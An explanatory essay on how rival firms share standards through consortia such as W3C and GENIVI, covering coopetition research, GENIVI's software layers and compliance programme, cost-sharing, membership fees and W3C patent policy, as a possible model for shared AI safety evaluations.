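# Standards consortia such as W3C and GENIVI as a model for shared AI safety evaluations

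## Rival firms, shared standards and AI safety evaluations

Companies that compete for the same customers often write technical standards together. Apple, Google and Mozilla make rival web browsers, but their engineers agree on how a browser should read a web page. BMW, General Motors and PSA Peugeot Citroën sold rival cars when they set out to build common software for dashboard screens and radios. Much of this work happens in standards consortia, which are membership bodies, usually funded by companies, that write specifications outside the formal national and international standards organisations. A specification sets out what members have agreed a conforming product must do.

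Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test new models for many of the same dangerous abilities. They might be able to share these tests through a body like the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, or the GENIVI Alliance, which built common software for car infotainment. In 2026 the three companies were planning a joint body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

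### Coopetition

Management researchers call this arrangement coopetition, meaning cooperation between firms that also compete with each other. Several people have invented the term independently. An American oyster company used it in 1913 for its dealers, who were to cooperate for the good of the brand while selling against each other in the same city. In *Coopetition*, a review of the research, Walley (2007) found rival claims about who coined the modern term. One writer dated it to his own work in 1991, while others credited Ray Noorda, the head of the software company Novell, in the 1980s.

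The word spread after 1996, when Adam Brandenburger of Harvard and Barry Nalebuff of Yale published the book *Co-opetition*. They drew on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. *Why Can’t a Game Be More Like a Business?*, a review of the book, notes that they chose games in which all the players can gain or all can lose. In sport, by contrast, one side's gain is the other's loss. The review also notes that they urged readers to think about changing the rules as well as playing by them. Nalebuff and Brandenburger (1997), in an article also titled *Co‐opetition*, objected to describing business as war, since a price war may leave no victor.

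Their main tool is a diagram called the value net, which places a firm at the centre and four kinds of party around it: customers, suppliers, competitors and complementors. A competitor's product makes the firm's own product less valuable to customers, while a complementor's product makes it more valuable. One company can be both. For example, two browser makers compete when people choose which browser to install, but they are complementors when both browsers display pages in the same way, because more people then find it worthwhile to publish on the web.

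A study of Swedish and Finnish industries by Maria Bengtsson and Sören Kock, published in 2000, found that rivals tend to cooperate on activities far from the customer and compete on those close to it. In the common pattern that Walley describes, firms share research, buying or production, and compete in distribution, marketing, sales and service. For example, *Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena* (2016) describes how the Toyota Aygo, Peugeot 108 and Citroën C1 city cars shared a body and were built in one factory, a joint venture between Toyota and PSA, but were sold under three badges. Apple, Google and Samsung worked together on web-browsing software even while they were fighting each other over patents.

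Engineers in consortia often call the shared part non-differentiating work, meaning work that every firm needs but that does not lead customers to choose one firm over another.

Rivals tend to cooperate on activities far from the customer, but there are exceptions. Lindström and Polsa (2015), in *Coopetition close to the customer*, studied a network of small and medium-sized information technology firms that shared branding, marketing, service delivery and even some customers, while competing on price, local services and marketing campaigns. Geographical distance between the firms was one of the things that helped, so the case is a limited guide to a handful of AI developers that sell to the same customers worldwide.

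Bengtsson and Kock also thought that one person can follow only one of the two logics at a time, so they advised firms either to give cooperation and competition to separate teams or to let an intermediary coordinate the relationship. A consortium is one such intermediary, since engineers cooperate there and compete when they return to their employers. Other researchers favour handling both forces together. *Striking the right balance in tension management* calls this the "integration principle" and contrasts it with the "separation principle" that Bengtsson and Kock's advice follows. The disagreement matters for AI safety testing because a team that helps to write a shared test may also have to run it on its own employer's unreleased model a few weeks before launch.

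Classical economics treated cooperation between rivals as collusion, and a 1996 article dismissed coopetition as "market-rigging". Walley proposes judging cooperation by its effect on consumers, so that it counts as collusion if it penalises them but not if it benefits both them and the firms. A shared safety test could do either. Developers might pool their money to build a harder test than any of them could afford alone, or they might settle on an easy one that none of their models would fail.

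### Kinds of standards body

Four kinds of organisation do work that looks similar from outside.

| Kind of body | Who takes part | What it mainly produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards body | National standards organisations, which send delegates and vote | Standards that laws and public contracts often cite | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |
| Standards consortium | Companies and other organisations that join directly, usually for a fee | Specifications, sometimes with tests and code | W3C |
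| Open-source project | Anyone whose code the maintainers accept | Working software under a public licence | WebKit, a browser engine |
| Trade association | Firms in one industry | Lobbying, statistics and guidance | European Automobile Manufacturers' Association |

A company that wants to change an ISO standard works through a country's delegation, whereas one that wants to change a web standard joins W3C and sends its own engineers.

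Real bodies do not fit neatly into these rows. GENIVI was a consortium that also ran open-source projects, and it had the US tax status of a business league, 501(c)(6), the usual status for trade associations. W3C has charitable status, 501(c)(3), according to its *Corporation* page. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the web relies on, has no members, and people take part in it as individuals.

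Joining a consortium does not make rivals cooperative. Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on web and internet standards, remembers W3C's attempt in the 2000s to standardise Web Services, a way for machines to exchange data. IBM, Microsoft and Oracle fought over the outcome, and the effort "did not end well". In *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?*, Nottingham (2024) treats that episode as an exception. In his experience, companies in these bodies mostly compete in implementation and delivery, by building better products on the shared standard. He attributes this to the research culture that produced the internet and the web, and to people who keep working on the same standard when they change employers. He adds that the practice is specific to internet bodies and that, from what he gathers, other industries often have not adopted it. This is one participant's account,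 but if he is right, AI developers could adopt W3C's rules and still not get the same results.

### W3C and GENIVI

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded W3C in October 1994 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to W3C's *History*, many companies investing in the web had urged its creation, and the European Commission and DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported it. W3C's best-known standards are HTML, the language for the content of web pages, and CSS, the language for their appearance. Anyone may implement its standards without paying royalties. For 28 years W3C was not a legal entity, and its staff were employed by universities and research institutes, eventually in the United States, Europe, Japan and China. It became an independent non-profit organisation in January 2023. According to W3C's *Who we are*, it had 335 members in January 2026, including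 companies, universities and government agencies, and has a staff of about 50. Membership dues provide most of its funding.

Eight companies founded GENIVI in March 2009: the carmakers BMW, General Motors and PSA Peugeot Citroën, the parts suppliers Delphi, Magneti Marelli and Visteon, the chipmaker Intel and the software company Wind River. The name combines "Geneva" with IVI, short for in-vehicle infotainment, which covers a car's navigation, music and telephone functions. Members developed shared software on top of Linux, the open-source operating system, and each firm used it as the base for its own product. In October 2021 the alliance renamed itself the Connected Vehicle Systems Alliance (COVESA) as its work moved towards vehicle data and cloud services. COVESA (2026) reports about 100 member organisations, including makers of cars and trucks, their suppliers and technology companies.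 Its members now produce guidance, specifications and open-source code, which COVESA says companies can use to develop commercial products.

### The six parts of a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability or behaves harmfully. Developers maintain and run these tests in collections called evaluation suites.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an untrained person with a dangerous laboratory task, such as growing a harmful virus. The evaluation has six parts.

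1. Tasks: the questions or assignments for the model. Here virologists write 100 questions, each about a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and ask the model what to change.
2. Harness: the software that runs the model on the tasks, records what it does and computes scores. It also controls practical matters, such as whether the model can search the web and how long it may work.
3. Elicitation: the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most the model can do. The version on public sale might refuse many of these questions, and a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. Evaluators may therefore test a copy that they have trained not to refuse.
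4. Grader: the person or program that decides whether an answer is right. This could be an answer key, a panel of virologists with a marking scheme, or a second AI model.
5. Threshold for action: the result at which the developer has to do something, together with what it has to do. In this example, if the model outscores a typical virologist, the developer holds back the release until it has added safeguards.
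6. Published report: what the developer tells outsiders about the test and the result.

The parts of an evaluation depend on each other, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a typical virologist answers 40 of the 100 questions correctly. Under a plain prompt, the model refuses half of them and gets 25 right, well below the threshold. When the evaluators give a search tool to the copy that does not refuse, it gets 55 right. The questions, grader and threshold are the same in both runs, but the developer could release the model after the first and not after the second. Two developers could therefore share all 100 questions and still publish scores that aren't comparable, because they ran the test differently.

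A shared list of questions is therefore not enough for a common suite, even though the questions look like the easiest part to share. Developers would also need some agreement on elicitation, which draws on what each developer knows about getting the best out of its own model.

### Making products work together and measuring them

A web standard makes products work together. If two browsers read the same page differently, its developer must write it twice or accept that some visitors will find it broken, which makes both browsers less valuable. Each browser maker gains from following the standard as long as the others do too, and nobody has to force them. A safety evaluation, by contrast, measures a product. A model works no better for its customers when a rival's model takes the same test, and a bad result may embarrass the maker or delay a launch.

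The closer equivalent on the web is the conformance test, which checks whether a product does what a specification requires. Failing one can embarrass a browser maker too, but the maker benefits from fixing the browser because more pages then work in it. Unlike a browser maker, a developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities can pass by making less effort, because weak elicitation lowers the score and makes the model look safer than it is.

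It is also unclear which side of Bengtsson and Kock's line a safety evaluation falls on. Customers never see the harness and have no reason to care who wrote it, but they may well see the score, and a developer can advertise a good one. Some dangerous capabilities are also close to valuable ones. For example, the virology knowledge that puts a model over a risk threshold could help sell it to a drug company.

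Developers still have reasons to cooperate. Virologists who can write good questions are scarce and expensive, and a test that several rivals accept is harder to dismiss as self-serving. A serious accident with one company's model would probably bring suspicion and regulation on the others. But most of these benefits go to the whole industry, so a firm could enjoy many of them while contributing little. Walley writes that coopetitive relationships can end when one party gets a poor return, when the parties distrust each other or when confidential information leaks. Leaks would be a particular problem here, since test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them.

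W3C worked on a standard called Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow the user's activity. It asked advertising companies to accept a loss, since they depend on that information. In Nottingham's account, the specification failed because the participants could not agree on what the term meant and because adoption was voluntary. AI developers who tried to write a common threshold for dangerous capabilities could likewise disagree over what counts as dangerous and whether anyone has to act on the result.

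## How GENIVI divided shared from proprietary car software

According to Linux Magazine's *CeBIT 2009* (2009), BMW's software team had spent several months building Linux infotainment software with Wind River before GENIVI existed. The software was at first for luxury cars, and the team had long wanted other companies to join. General Motors, PSA, Intel and three parts suppliers joined in March 2009. Graham Smethurst, who ran infotainment at BMW, said the partners would collaborate "in non-differentiating areas of the architecture" so that each could concentrate on features for its own customers.

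### Why carmakers wanted to share

Carmakers at the time wrote little infotainment software themselves. A carmaker sent a list of requirements to a large parts supplier, which delivered a finished unit, and work on the next unit started largely from scratch. The master's thesis *Study on Open Source In-Vehicle Infotainment (IVI) Software Platforms* (Klavmark and Vikingsson, 2015) adds that this made the carmaker dependent on whatever tools and features the supplier offered.

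Eckert (2016), in *Research on OSS contributions within the automotive and the embedded systems industry*, looked at why companies outside the software business write open-source software together. He held nine interviews in 2014 and 2015 with people from GENIVI and from PolarSys, a similar group for aerospace and energy software, and read documents such as GENIVI's bylaws. He found three reasons for GENIVI:

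- Cost. A complex infotainment system can cost millions of dollars, and carmakers could split the part that they all needed.
- Dependence on suppliers. A carmaker that bought a sealed unit had to keep buying it. With the source code in hand, it could divide the work among several firms and, as one interviewee put it, "create more competition in this market".
- Speed. A new phone took 12 to 18 months to reach the market and a new car three to five years, but drivers expected the car's screen to keep up with the phone.

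None of Eckert's listed interviewees represented a carmaker, so these accounts of what carmakers wanted come mostly from the alliance's own staff and officers. The carmakers said the same thing themselves, at least on cost. In Electronic Design's *Alliance Launches Open-Source In-Vehicle Infotainment Development Platform* (2009), a General Motors executive speaks of "sharing development costs", and a PSA manager wants to avoid "unnecessary rework on mature technologies" during the recession.

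The carmakers cooperated with each other partly to make their suppliers compete harder, and many of those suppliers also joined the alliance, which complicates the usual picture of coopetition.

### What each layer contained

Engineers describe an infotainment system as a stack of layers, each relying on those below it. GENIVI's members shared the middle layers and kept the top ones proprietary.

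| Layer | What it does | Treatment in GENIVI |
|---|---|---|
| Screen design | Menus, buttons and voice commands | Proprietary |
| Applications | Navigation, music player, telephone | Proprietary |
| Application interfaces | Let an application request something from the software below, such as the car's speed | Shared |
| Middleware | Services that many applications need, such as deciding which sound to play | Shared, and the main focus of the work |
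| Operating system | Manages the processor, memory and attached devices | Shared: Linux, with some adaptations |
| Board support package | Fits the operating system to a particular circuit board | Outside GENIVI |

Thelin (2013), in *A Qt-based GENIVI Stack*, a set of slides from an infotainment software company, draws the boundaries in the same places.

The software that manages a car's sound is an example of middleware that seemed safe to share. When a bumper sensor detects a wall, this software has to interrupt the music with an alarm. Every car with such a sensor needs it, but hardly anyone chooses a car because of it. Buyers do notice how the map looks and how many taps it takes to make a call, so the carmakers kept the software for those features proprietary.

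GENIVI's members wrote very little of the shared software from scratch. In *ALS*, a report from an automotive Linux conference, Willis (2012) gives one speaker's estimate that 80% of the platform would be existing open-source code, 15% existing code with extensions and 5% new code. The GENIVI Alliance (2012) likewise said it had adopted or adapted 95% of its components from existing projects. Willis found these figures hard to reconcile with the alliance's diagram, in which quite a few components were still only requirements. Still, much of the members' work must have been agreeing on which existing software to use.

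Carmakers had the first say in those agreements, according to *Business economics drive open source strategies* (Hoffmann, 2011), an account by Intel's director on the GENIVI board. A carmaker headed each expert group, which listed what the software had to do, and the other carmakers checked the list. One large supplier then wrote the technical specification, and other suppliers revised it. Hoffmann also wanted GENIVI to leave at least 5% of each layer open for firms to solve problems and innovate, which would put some proprietary software inside the shared layers as well as above them.

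GENIVI's default software licence, the Mozilla Public License 2.0, also separated shared code from proprietary code. A firm that distributes a changed version of a shared file must publish the changes, but it may combine the file with proprietary code. A carmaker could therefore build its own applications on the shared software without publishing their source code.

### The layer manager

A dashboard screen often must show several things at once. The driver may be following a map when a call comes in, then shift into reverse, which brings up the rear camera. The layer manager is the middleware that orders these images and displays the right one on top.

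Before GENIVI, companies tended to build layer management into their screen-design software, as Willis explains. That software was proprietary, so each company wrote its own version of something they all needed. GENIVI's members found no suitable open-source project and developed a layer manager inside the alliance, though at first outsiders could not see the code. In September 2012 the alliance announced that it would open three components to the public: the layer manager, an audio manager and a tool for recording diagnostic messages.

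The published code did not come into common use because most open-source developers were working with other display software. Linux was moving to Wayland, a protocol through which programs put their windows on a screen, so GENIVI's members turned their work into an extension to Wayland. Qt's *Wayland IVI Extension Protocol, version 1.9.1* lists 2013 copyrights for Denso, a Japanese parts supplier, and BMW Car IT. The extension worked with Weston, a basic display program for Wayland, but Thelin noted that year that someone would have to rewrite it for Qt, a popular toolkit for building on-screen interfaces.

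Qt's developers eventually accepted the code, after what COVESA, GENIVI's successor, calls a "somewhat arduous trek". COVESA credits BMW, Intel and three other firms with key roles, and says members now get a production-quality version built by a supplier.

The finished component itself separates shared code from proprietary code. According to the documentation for Weston's *ivi-shell*, shared modules handle screens, layers and groups of layers, and a controller decides how to arrange them. The supplied controller is a sample "usually replaced by IVI system vendors". Two carmakers can therefore use the same code to raise a picture to the top of the screen and write their own rules for when to do so.

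This wider use also left GENIVI with less control. *GENIVI 13th AMM ILM Team* (GENIVI Alliance, 2015) shows that by 2015 part of the code was in the alliance's own repository and part was in Weston, an independent project. Fixing one part could require changing the other, so GENIVI's engineers had to coordinate with non-members who had no obligation to the alliance.

### The compliance programme

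In August 2011 GENIVI began approving products as "GENIVI compliant", after 14 months of work on the requirements. The GENIVI Alliance (2011) named five successful applicants: Canonical, Mentor Graphics, MontaVista, Wind River and the Linux Foundation. Each offered a version of Linux for cars.

GENIVI's specification listed the components of a compliant platform and marked each one mandatory or optional. Klavmark and Vikingsson describe three types of component, each of which gave suppliers a different amount of freedom.

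| Type | What the specification fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | What the component must be able to do | Web browser |
| Abstract | Its behaviour and its interfaces with other components | Service that reads the car's sensors |
| Specific | The actual source code | Linux kernel, the core of the operating system |

A supplier could write its own browser or buy a proprietary one and still comply if the browser met the requirements, but it had to use the specified kernel. An optional component could also be specific, in which case a supplier could leave it out but not replace it.

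Members tested their own platforms against the specification and registered the result. Those whose platforms met it could use the GENIVI trademark in advertising and bids for contracts. The alliance revised the specification about twice a year. When version 2.0 came out in April 2012, AI Online reported that approvals under version 1.0 would expire a year later and that every product had to state which version it met. Version 2.0 also excluded all software licensed under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, because the license's terms conflicted with some carmakers' policies.

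Suppliers cared about the trademark because they risked losing orders without it. Jaguar Land Rover's head of infotainment said at the launch that his company and other carmakers were already asking for compliance when they invited bids. By the time of a later announcement, 18 members had compliant platforms. AI developers mostly build and test their own models, so a shared safety evaluation would need some other party with the power to demand it.

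The programme had weaknesses as a test. It aimed to make components easier to integrate, and did not promise that software written for one compliant platform would run unchanged on every other. Only members could see the full specification or use the test tools, so outsiders could not repeat a check. Klavmark and Vikingsson cite the analyst firm VisionMobile's advice that a compliance process should be as independent and transparent as possible, to stop a company from tampering with it.

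GENIVI's board ended the compliance programme when the alliance was about 12 years old. COVESA says the programme had achieved its purpose, since carmakers had adopted Linux and many suppliers now sold mature systems. This is the organisation's assessment of its own work, but a compliance mark plausibly matters less once buyers know the sellers.

### What a firm saves by sharing

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a component such as the layer manager costs C a year to develop and maintain. If n firms split this equally, each pays C/n. Each also spends k on coordination, for example on meetings and on adapting its plans to everyone else's. Compared with working alone, sharing saves each firm

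C(1 − 1/n) − k.

Suppose a component costs $12 million a year (C), four firms can share it (n), and coordination costs each of them $1 million a year (k). A firm that shares pays $3 million for the component and $1 million for coordination, so it saves $8 million a year compared with working alone. It should share if exclusive use of the component would be worth less than that. Few carmakers would earn an extra $8 million a year from a private layer manager, but a distinctive screen design could easily be worth more.

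Adding partners saves money only up to a point. A fifth firm would cut each firm's share of the development cost from $3 million to $2.4 million, but if it also raised each firm's coordination costs by more than $600,000, the first four would be better off without it. Hoffmann expected GENIVI's members to spend more than usual on their first product and to save time and money on the second.

Open-source software also has a problem that economists call free-riding, in which a firm uses the result without helping to pay for it. If one of the four firms leaves, the other three pay $5 million each, which is still much less than $12 million, so they have good reason to continue. The firm that left saves its entire $4 million and still uses the published component. Each of the others can reason the same way, and if they all leave, nobody maintains the component.

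Membership therefore has to offer something that a free-rider cannot get, worth at least $4 million a year in this example. That could be influence, since a carmaker that helps write the requirements can make sure the component suits its next car, while a free-rider has to use the component as it is. Members' engineers also know the code better, so they can fix it faster.

GENIVI at first prevented free-riding by keeping its code from non-members. This also shut out volunteers who might have improved the software, a drawback Willis pointed out at the time. After 2012 the alliance published most of the code but reserved the full specification, the test tools and the compliance mark for members, who paid annual fees in three tiers.

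### Research on rivals in open-source projects

Jose Teixeira, an information systems researcher in Finland, has studied several such projects. He and a colleague, Lin, proposed the word "open-coopetition" in 2014 for cooperation between competitors on open-source software. One of their cases was WebKit, a browser engine shared by rivals including Google. Google later copied the code and developed it separately as Blink, with contributions from Samsung and Intel. An open-source licence allows this, so a member that loses an argument can leave and take a copy of the shared code.

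His later study with Mian and Hytti, *Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena*, examines OpenStack, software for running cloud computing centres. About 200 firms contributed to it, and several, including HP, Canonical and Rackspace, sold competing services that ran on it. The researchers read company announcements and press reports, and used records of who had changed which code to map how cooperation between the firms developed. They concluded that open development and weak intellectual property rights make it easier for a firm to move information and resources between its alliances. That advantage shrinks when partners have to keep the shared material secret, as they would with safety evaluation questions.

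Teixeira's *Towards understanding open-coopetition* (2023) uses interviews and public online records to study four open-source projects in the car industry. He warns that firms in such projects risk seeing their products become commodities, attracting free-riders, and giving away more knowledge than they intended. His preliminary results are more general, namely that cars contain increasingly complex software and that the car industry is coming to resemble the software industry.

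The studies show that rivals can sustain joint projects and suggest why they do, but none measures whether the firms saved money. The evidence for cost savings comes mainly from what participants say.

### GENIVI code in production cars

The best evidence that GENIVI's software reached drivers comes from BMW. In January 2011, Wind River and Magneti Marelli announced an infotainment system built to GENIVI's specification. Brown (2011) reported in *Wind River teams with BMW and Magneti Marelli on infotainment system* that BMW would be the first to sell it, in entry-level and mid-level units. BMW introduced its first GENIVI head unit, the central computer for navigation, communications and entertainment, in November 2013. The founders had promised a first version of the platform for the summer of 2009, more than four years earlier.

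AI Online's *GENIVI Alliance Receives Supplier Innovation Award from BMW Group*, which carries the alliance's press text, adds that many BMW models came to use the unit. It quotes a BMW senior vice president as saying that suppliers now provided a GENIVI-compliant platform by default. BMW had also begun a second project that would reuse code from the first, and Hoffmann expected the savings to appear there.

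There is less evidence for other carmakers. A headline in COVESA's *GENIVI Press Release Archive* announces a joint programme with Renault and Nissan. On Google Summer of Code's *GENIVI Alliance* page, which invited students to work on the alliance's projects, GENIVI said that production vehicles worldwide used several of its components. Neither source gives a number of cars. It is safe to say that one large carmaker sold GENIVI software in many models and that at least one other group planned to. How far it spread beyond them is unclear, partly because a firm can use open-source code without telling anyone.

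### How the line moved

GENIVI soon had a competitor with much the same purpose. On 19 September 2012, the day GENIVI announced that it would open its components, the Linux Foundation (2012) launched Automotive Grade Linux with Jaguar Land Rover, Nissan and Toyota among its first carmakers. Jaguar Land Rover, Nissan and Intel belonged to both groups. The new project accepted contributions from anyone and planned to cover instrument panels as well as infotainment. It also extended sharing further up the software stack by supplying working examples of a home screen, climate controls and other applications, which carmakers could replace with their own designs.

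GENIVI and Automotive Grade Linux also overlapped in their code. Automotive Grade Linux built on Tizen, an operating system whose car version met GENIVI's specification on two kinds of hardware. In 2015 Klavmark and Vikingsson compared both projects with a third that used Android, Google's operating system for phones. They judged GENIVI the most likely to be widely adopted because it had the most backers and the most mature software.

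They did not foresee that Google itself would offer a system to run the car's own screen. Carmakers can license Google's maps, voice assistant and app store with this system, Android Automotive. Polestar launched the first car with it in 2020. Volvo, Renault, Nissan and General Motors, all of which had joined GENIVI, adopted it too. A carmaker in the example above could now compare its $4 million share with Google's price. Google also offered applications, which GENIVI had left to each firm.

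A carmaker that chose Google gave up some of the independence from suppliers that GENIVI had promised. Thelin had seen the problem coming in 2013, when he put the question "Who owns the user?" on a slide and listed Google and the carmaker as possible answers. Volvo's ties to Google have since extended beyond the car. Leggett (2026), in *Software gains cut Volvo Cars infotainment dev feature costs by 40%*, reports on work at Volvo by Google Cloud and the consultancy Accenture. The two firms were describing their own work, but carmakers had hoped to get this kind of saving from a consortium.

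GENIVI's board turned to making different operating systems work together, and the alliance gave up the idea of one shared infotainment platform when it became COVESA in 2021. In a statement published by COVESA, a BMW manager welcomed its evolution "from its IVI platform into a comprehensive mobile ecosystem alliance". The board did not mention Android when it explained the end of the compliance programme, though Google's progress probably contributed. Carmakers can benefit from common data formats even when they run different systems, whereas a common Linux platform is useful only to those that adopt it.

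Companies have since revived joint work on the lower layers in other parts of the car. In June 2025 eleven companies, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Bosch, agreed to develop open-source vehicle software together. In *Automotive industry signs Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the German car industry's association, VDA, justifies this much as GENIVI's founders had: users have no direct access to much of a car's software, so it does not differentiate one brand from another. The project, S-CORE, is middleware that connects the operating system to applications (S&P Global, *Germany leads open source automotive software*, 2025). Unlike GENIVI's middleware, it is meant for safety-critical functions, including automated driving.

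GENIVI wrote a detailed specification and let suppliers build to it. In S-CORE, the companies instead publish working software that becomes the standard through use, which members call a "code-first" approach. This leaves firms less room to interpret a document differently, but they have to work out more of their agreement in the code.

By January 2026 the group had grown to 32 companies, including Stellantis, the successor to PSA. VDA's *Automotive innovation through open collaboration* (2026) sets a goal of up to 40% less work on non-differentiating software and projects the first vehicles by 2030. The goal is well below the two-thirds saving in the example with four firms, probably in part because the example leaves out the work each company must do to fit the shared code into its own cars and test it there. AEEmobility's *Eclipse S-CORE v0.8 Released* reports that every module in version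 1.0 will need documented requirements, a verified design and traceable evidence of safety. Rivals are therefore sharing part of the safety work along with the code.

Carmakers now have many such groups to choose from. *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (2026), a review of the research, lists COVESA alongside AUTOSAR, SOAFEE and the working group behind S-CORE. Some firms prefer a single partner. Nissan and Honda agreed in September 2026 to develop and standardise control units and software together (Mishra, 2026, *Nissan and Honda to standardise core software for SDVs*). In the example, two firms would each pay $6 million plus coordination costs, more than each would in a group of four. But two companies have fewer people to persuade and can keep the result to themselves.

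## Membership rules, fees and patent commitments

A consortium needs general rules about who may join, what members pay and what patent commitments they make, unlike a partnership such as Nissan and Honda's, where the two companies chose each other. W3C gives every member the same vote whatever it pays, while GENIVI gave more power to members that paid more.

### Votes and fees at W3C

W3C admits organisations of any size and type, provided they accept its membership agreement, process rules and Patent Policy. According to W3C, individuals cannot become members, but a working group (a team that writes specifications) can bring in an outsider as an "invited expert" if its chair and W3C's staff agree.

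W3C's fees depend on a member's type and revenue and, for smaller organisations, on their country. The table gives the main dollar rates that W3C listed for memberships starting on 1 July 2024. The sample fees for April 2026 in W3C's *Membership Fees* match these rates.

| Organisation | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| Company with revenue of $1 billion or more | $77,000 |
| Company with revenue of $500 million to $1 billion | $68,500 |
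| Company with revenue of $50 million to $500 million | $25,000 |
| Smaller company, non-profit or government agency in a high-income country | $7,900 |
| New member with at most ten employees and revenue under $3 million, in a high-income country | $2,250 |
| Small company or non-profit in a lower-middle-income country, such as India | $1,905 |
| Small company or non-profit in a low-income country | $953 |

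In 1994 W3C charged large companies $50,000 and everyone else $5,000. The top fee has since risen by about half, which is less than US inflation, and the lowest fee has fallen to $953. The largest members now pay about 80 times as much as the smallest.

W3C members each get the same vote. W3C's *Amended and Restated Bylaws of World Wide Web Consortium, Inc* (2022), which the organisation replaced in September 2024, let members elect seven directors to a board of seven to thirteen. Members ranked the candidates, and any votes a candidate did not need went to those voters' next choices. Under this system, a candidate in an election for all seven seats needs just over an eighth of the votes, so a bloc with a bare majority cannot take every seat. No two directors could work for the same employer.

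The 2022 bylaws also made it harder for a small group to push through a decision at a poorly attended meeting. With 335 voting members, for example, a meeting needed at least 34 of them, and a motion at a meeting that small needed three-quarters of the votes, or 26. Once a fifth of the members attended, a simple majority was enough.

W3C members have equal votes, but those that can staff more working groups tend to have more influence. A member may join any group, and a company like Google can send engineers to dozens, while a small non-profit may struggle to staff one. These groups settle most technical questions by consensus, and the people who do the work have the most chances to persuade others.

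From 2014, W3C offered a limited membership that let a company pay a reduced fee for two years and take part in a single interest group, which discusses a subject but does not write standards. W3C dropped the offer in July 2025 because nobody had used it for several years. The current fee scale may also change, since W3C (2026) told members in a survey that it had "held active discussion about membership fees and tiers".

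### Paying for influence at GENIVI

GENIVI sold charter, core and associate memberships, and the companies that started the alliance were founding charter members. A firm's tier determined its rights to hold board seats and lead technical work.

Other consortia charge more openly for a board seat. The Web3D Consortium, which writes standards for three-dimensional graphics on the web, gives all its organisational members the same access and offers a board seat for an extra fee. According to its *Organization Membership*, an organisation with fewer than 100 staff and less than $5 million in revenue pays $2,500 a year, or $4,500 with the seat.

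Selling influence gives firms that might otherwise free-ride a reason to join, but it would be awkward for safety evaluations because the AI developers that could most easily afford the top tier are also the ones whose models would be tested. When a carmaker buys more say over a layer manager, it gets software that suits its cars better, and other members lose little. A developer that bought more say over a safety test might get an easier one, which would mostly harm people outside the consortium.

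### How W3C deals with patents

Besides charging a fee, W3C asks its members to make patent commitments under its Patent Policy. The policy is meant to prevent a company from helping to write a standard that requires its own patented invention, waiting until every browser maker has adopted it, and then demanding payment.

The policy applies to "essential claims". A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what it protects, and a claim is essential if nobody can follow the required parts of the specification without infringing it. Claims on general technology, such as chips or compilers, or on optional ways of building a product do not count. A browser maker therefore keeps its patents on techniques that make its own browser faster and gives up royalties only on what the specification requires of every browser. The policy makes a legal rule of much the same distinction that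 GENIVI drew between shared and proprietary software.

W3C sets out a procedure with fixed deadlines:

1. A company joins a working group. Membership of W3C alone creates no duty to license anything.
2. The group publishes its first public draft of a specification. The company now has 90 days to leave the group, in which case it owes nothing on that specification.
3. If it stays, it has 150 days from the same date to exclude particular patents. It must name each patent publicly and identify the part of the specification that would infringe it. Only drafts from the first 90 days count, so the company has at least 60 days to study the last of them.
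4. If it excludes nothing, it has promised to license all its essential claims in that draft free of charge. The licence is open to everyone in the world, including non-members, and the promise lasts for the life of the patents even if the company later leaves W3C.
5. When the group publishes a later draft for patent review, the company gets another 60 days to exclude patents, but only those that new material has made essential.

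The company does not have to sign anything at step 4, because silence counts as agreement. The deadline comes while the specification is still a draft and nobody knows how widely browsers will adopt it, so a company that waits to see whether its patent becomes valuable will be too late.

To protect itself, a patent owner may require anyone who uses its patents to license their own essential claims on the same terms, and may suspend the licence of a firm that sues it over the standard.

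These deadlines are routine at W3C. In August 2025, for example, W3C told the companies in its Web Editing Working Group that the 150-day window had closed for a draft on editing text inside web pages.

### After an exclusion

A company that excludes a patent may stay in the working group. W3C then sets up a Patent Advisory Group, made up mainly of representatives of the companies in the working group, together with its chair, W3C staff and a W3C lawyer. Technical work can continue in the meantime. The advisory group can reach six conclusions:

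- The problem has gone away, for example because the owner has agreed to a free licence.
- The working group should try to design around the patent.
- W3C should find out more about the patent or the licence on offer.
- The work should stop.
- W3C should withdraw the standard, if it has already published it.
- W3C should consider other licence terms, which could include payment.

The last option is deliberately hard to use. The advisory group must first have tried to solve the problem with the other three, and must then explain why the specification cannot serve its purpose without the patented technology and how the proposed terms would still allow wide adoption. The public and all W3C members can comment before W3C decides.

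In September 2025, W3C set up an advisory group for the Open Screen Application Protocol, which supports web features for showing or playing content on another screen. CADE's *W3C clears path for continued work on Open Screen Application Protocol* reports that the group recommended continuing the work.

W3C's patent policy cannot bind a company that stays out of the working group, so a patent owner that took no part in writing a standard can still demand royalties from everyone who uses it. When W3C asks, members must disclose any essential patents they know about, but they need not search for them.

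### The dispute over paid licences

W3C nearly adopted a weaker patent policy, published as a draft in August 2001, that would have allowed some standards to depend on patents available for a "reasonable and non-discriminatory" fee, as many other standards bodies do.

Open-source developers objected in large numbers during the public comment period. Anyone can copy and redistribute open-source software, so a project cannot count the copies or collect a fee for each one. Even a modest royalty could have shut such projects out of parts of the web, while large software companies would have paid it or traded patents with each other. W3C added open-source representatives to the group writing the policy, and its next draft required royalty-free licences.

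Tim Berners-Lee, then W3C's director, approved the final version of the patent policy in May 2003 (Cover Pages, 2003). Most of the people who changed the policy were not W3C members. If W3C had consulted only the companies that paid its fees, it might well have adopted the 2001 draft.

### Whether rivals join the same consortia

Two studies have used large datasets to examine who cooperates in standards work. In *Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia*, Baron and Pohlmann tested two explanations for why firms join. Firms with complementary technology might ally to outvote everyone else, or direct rivals might meet in a smaller group to settle their disputes before going to a formal standards body.

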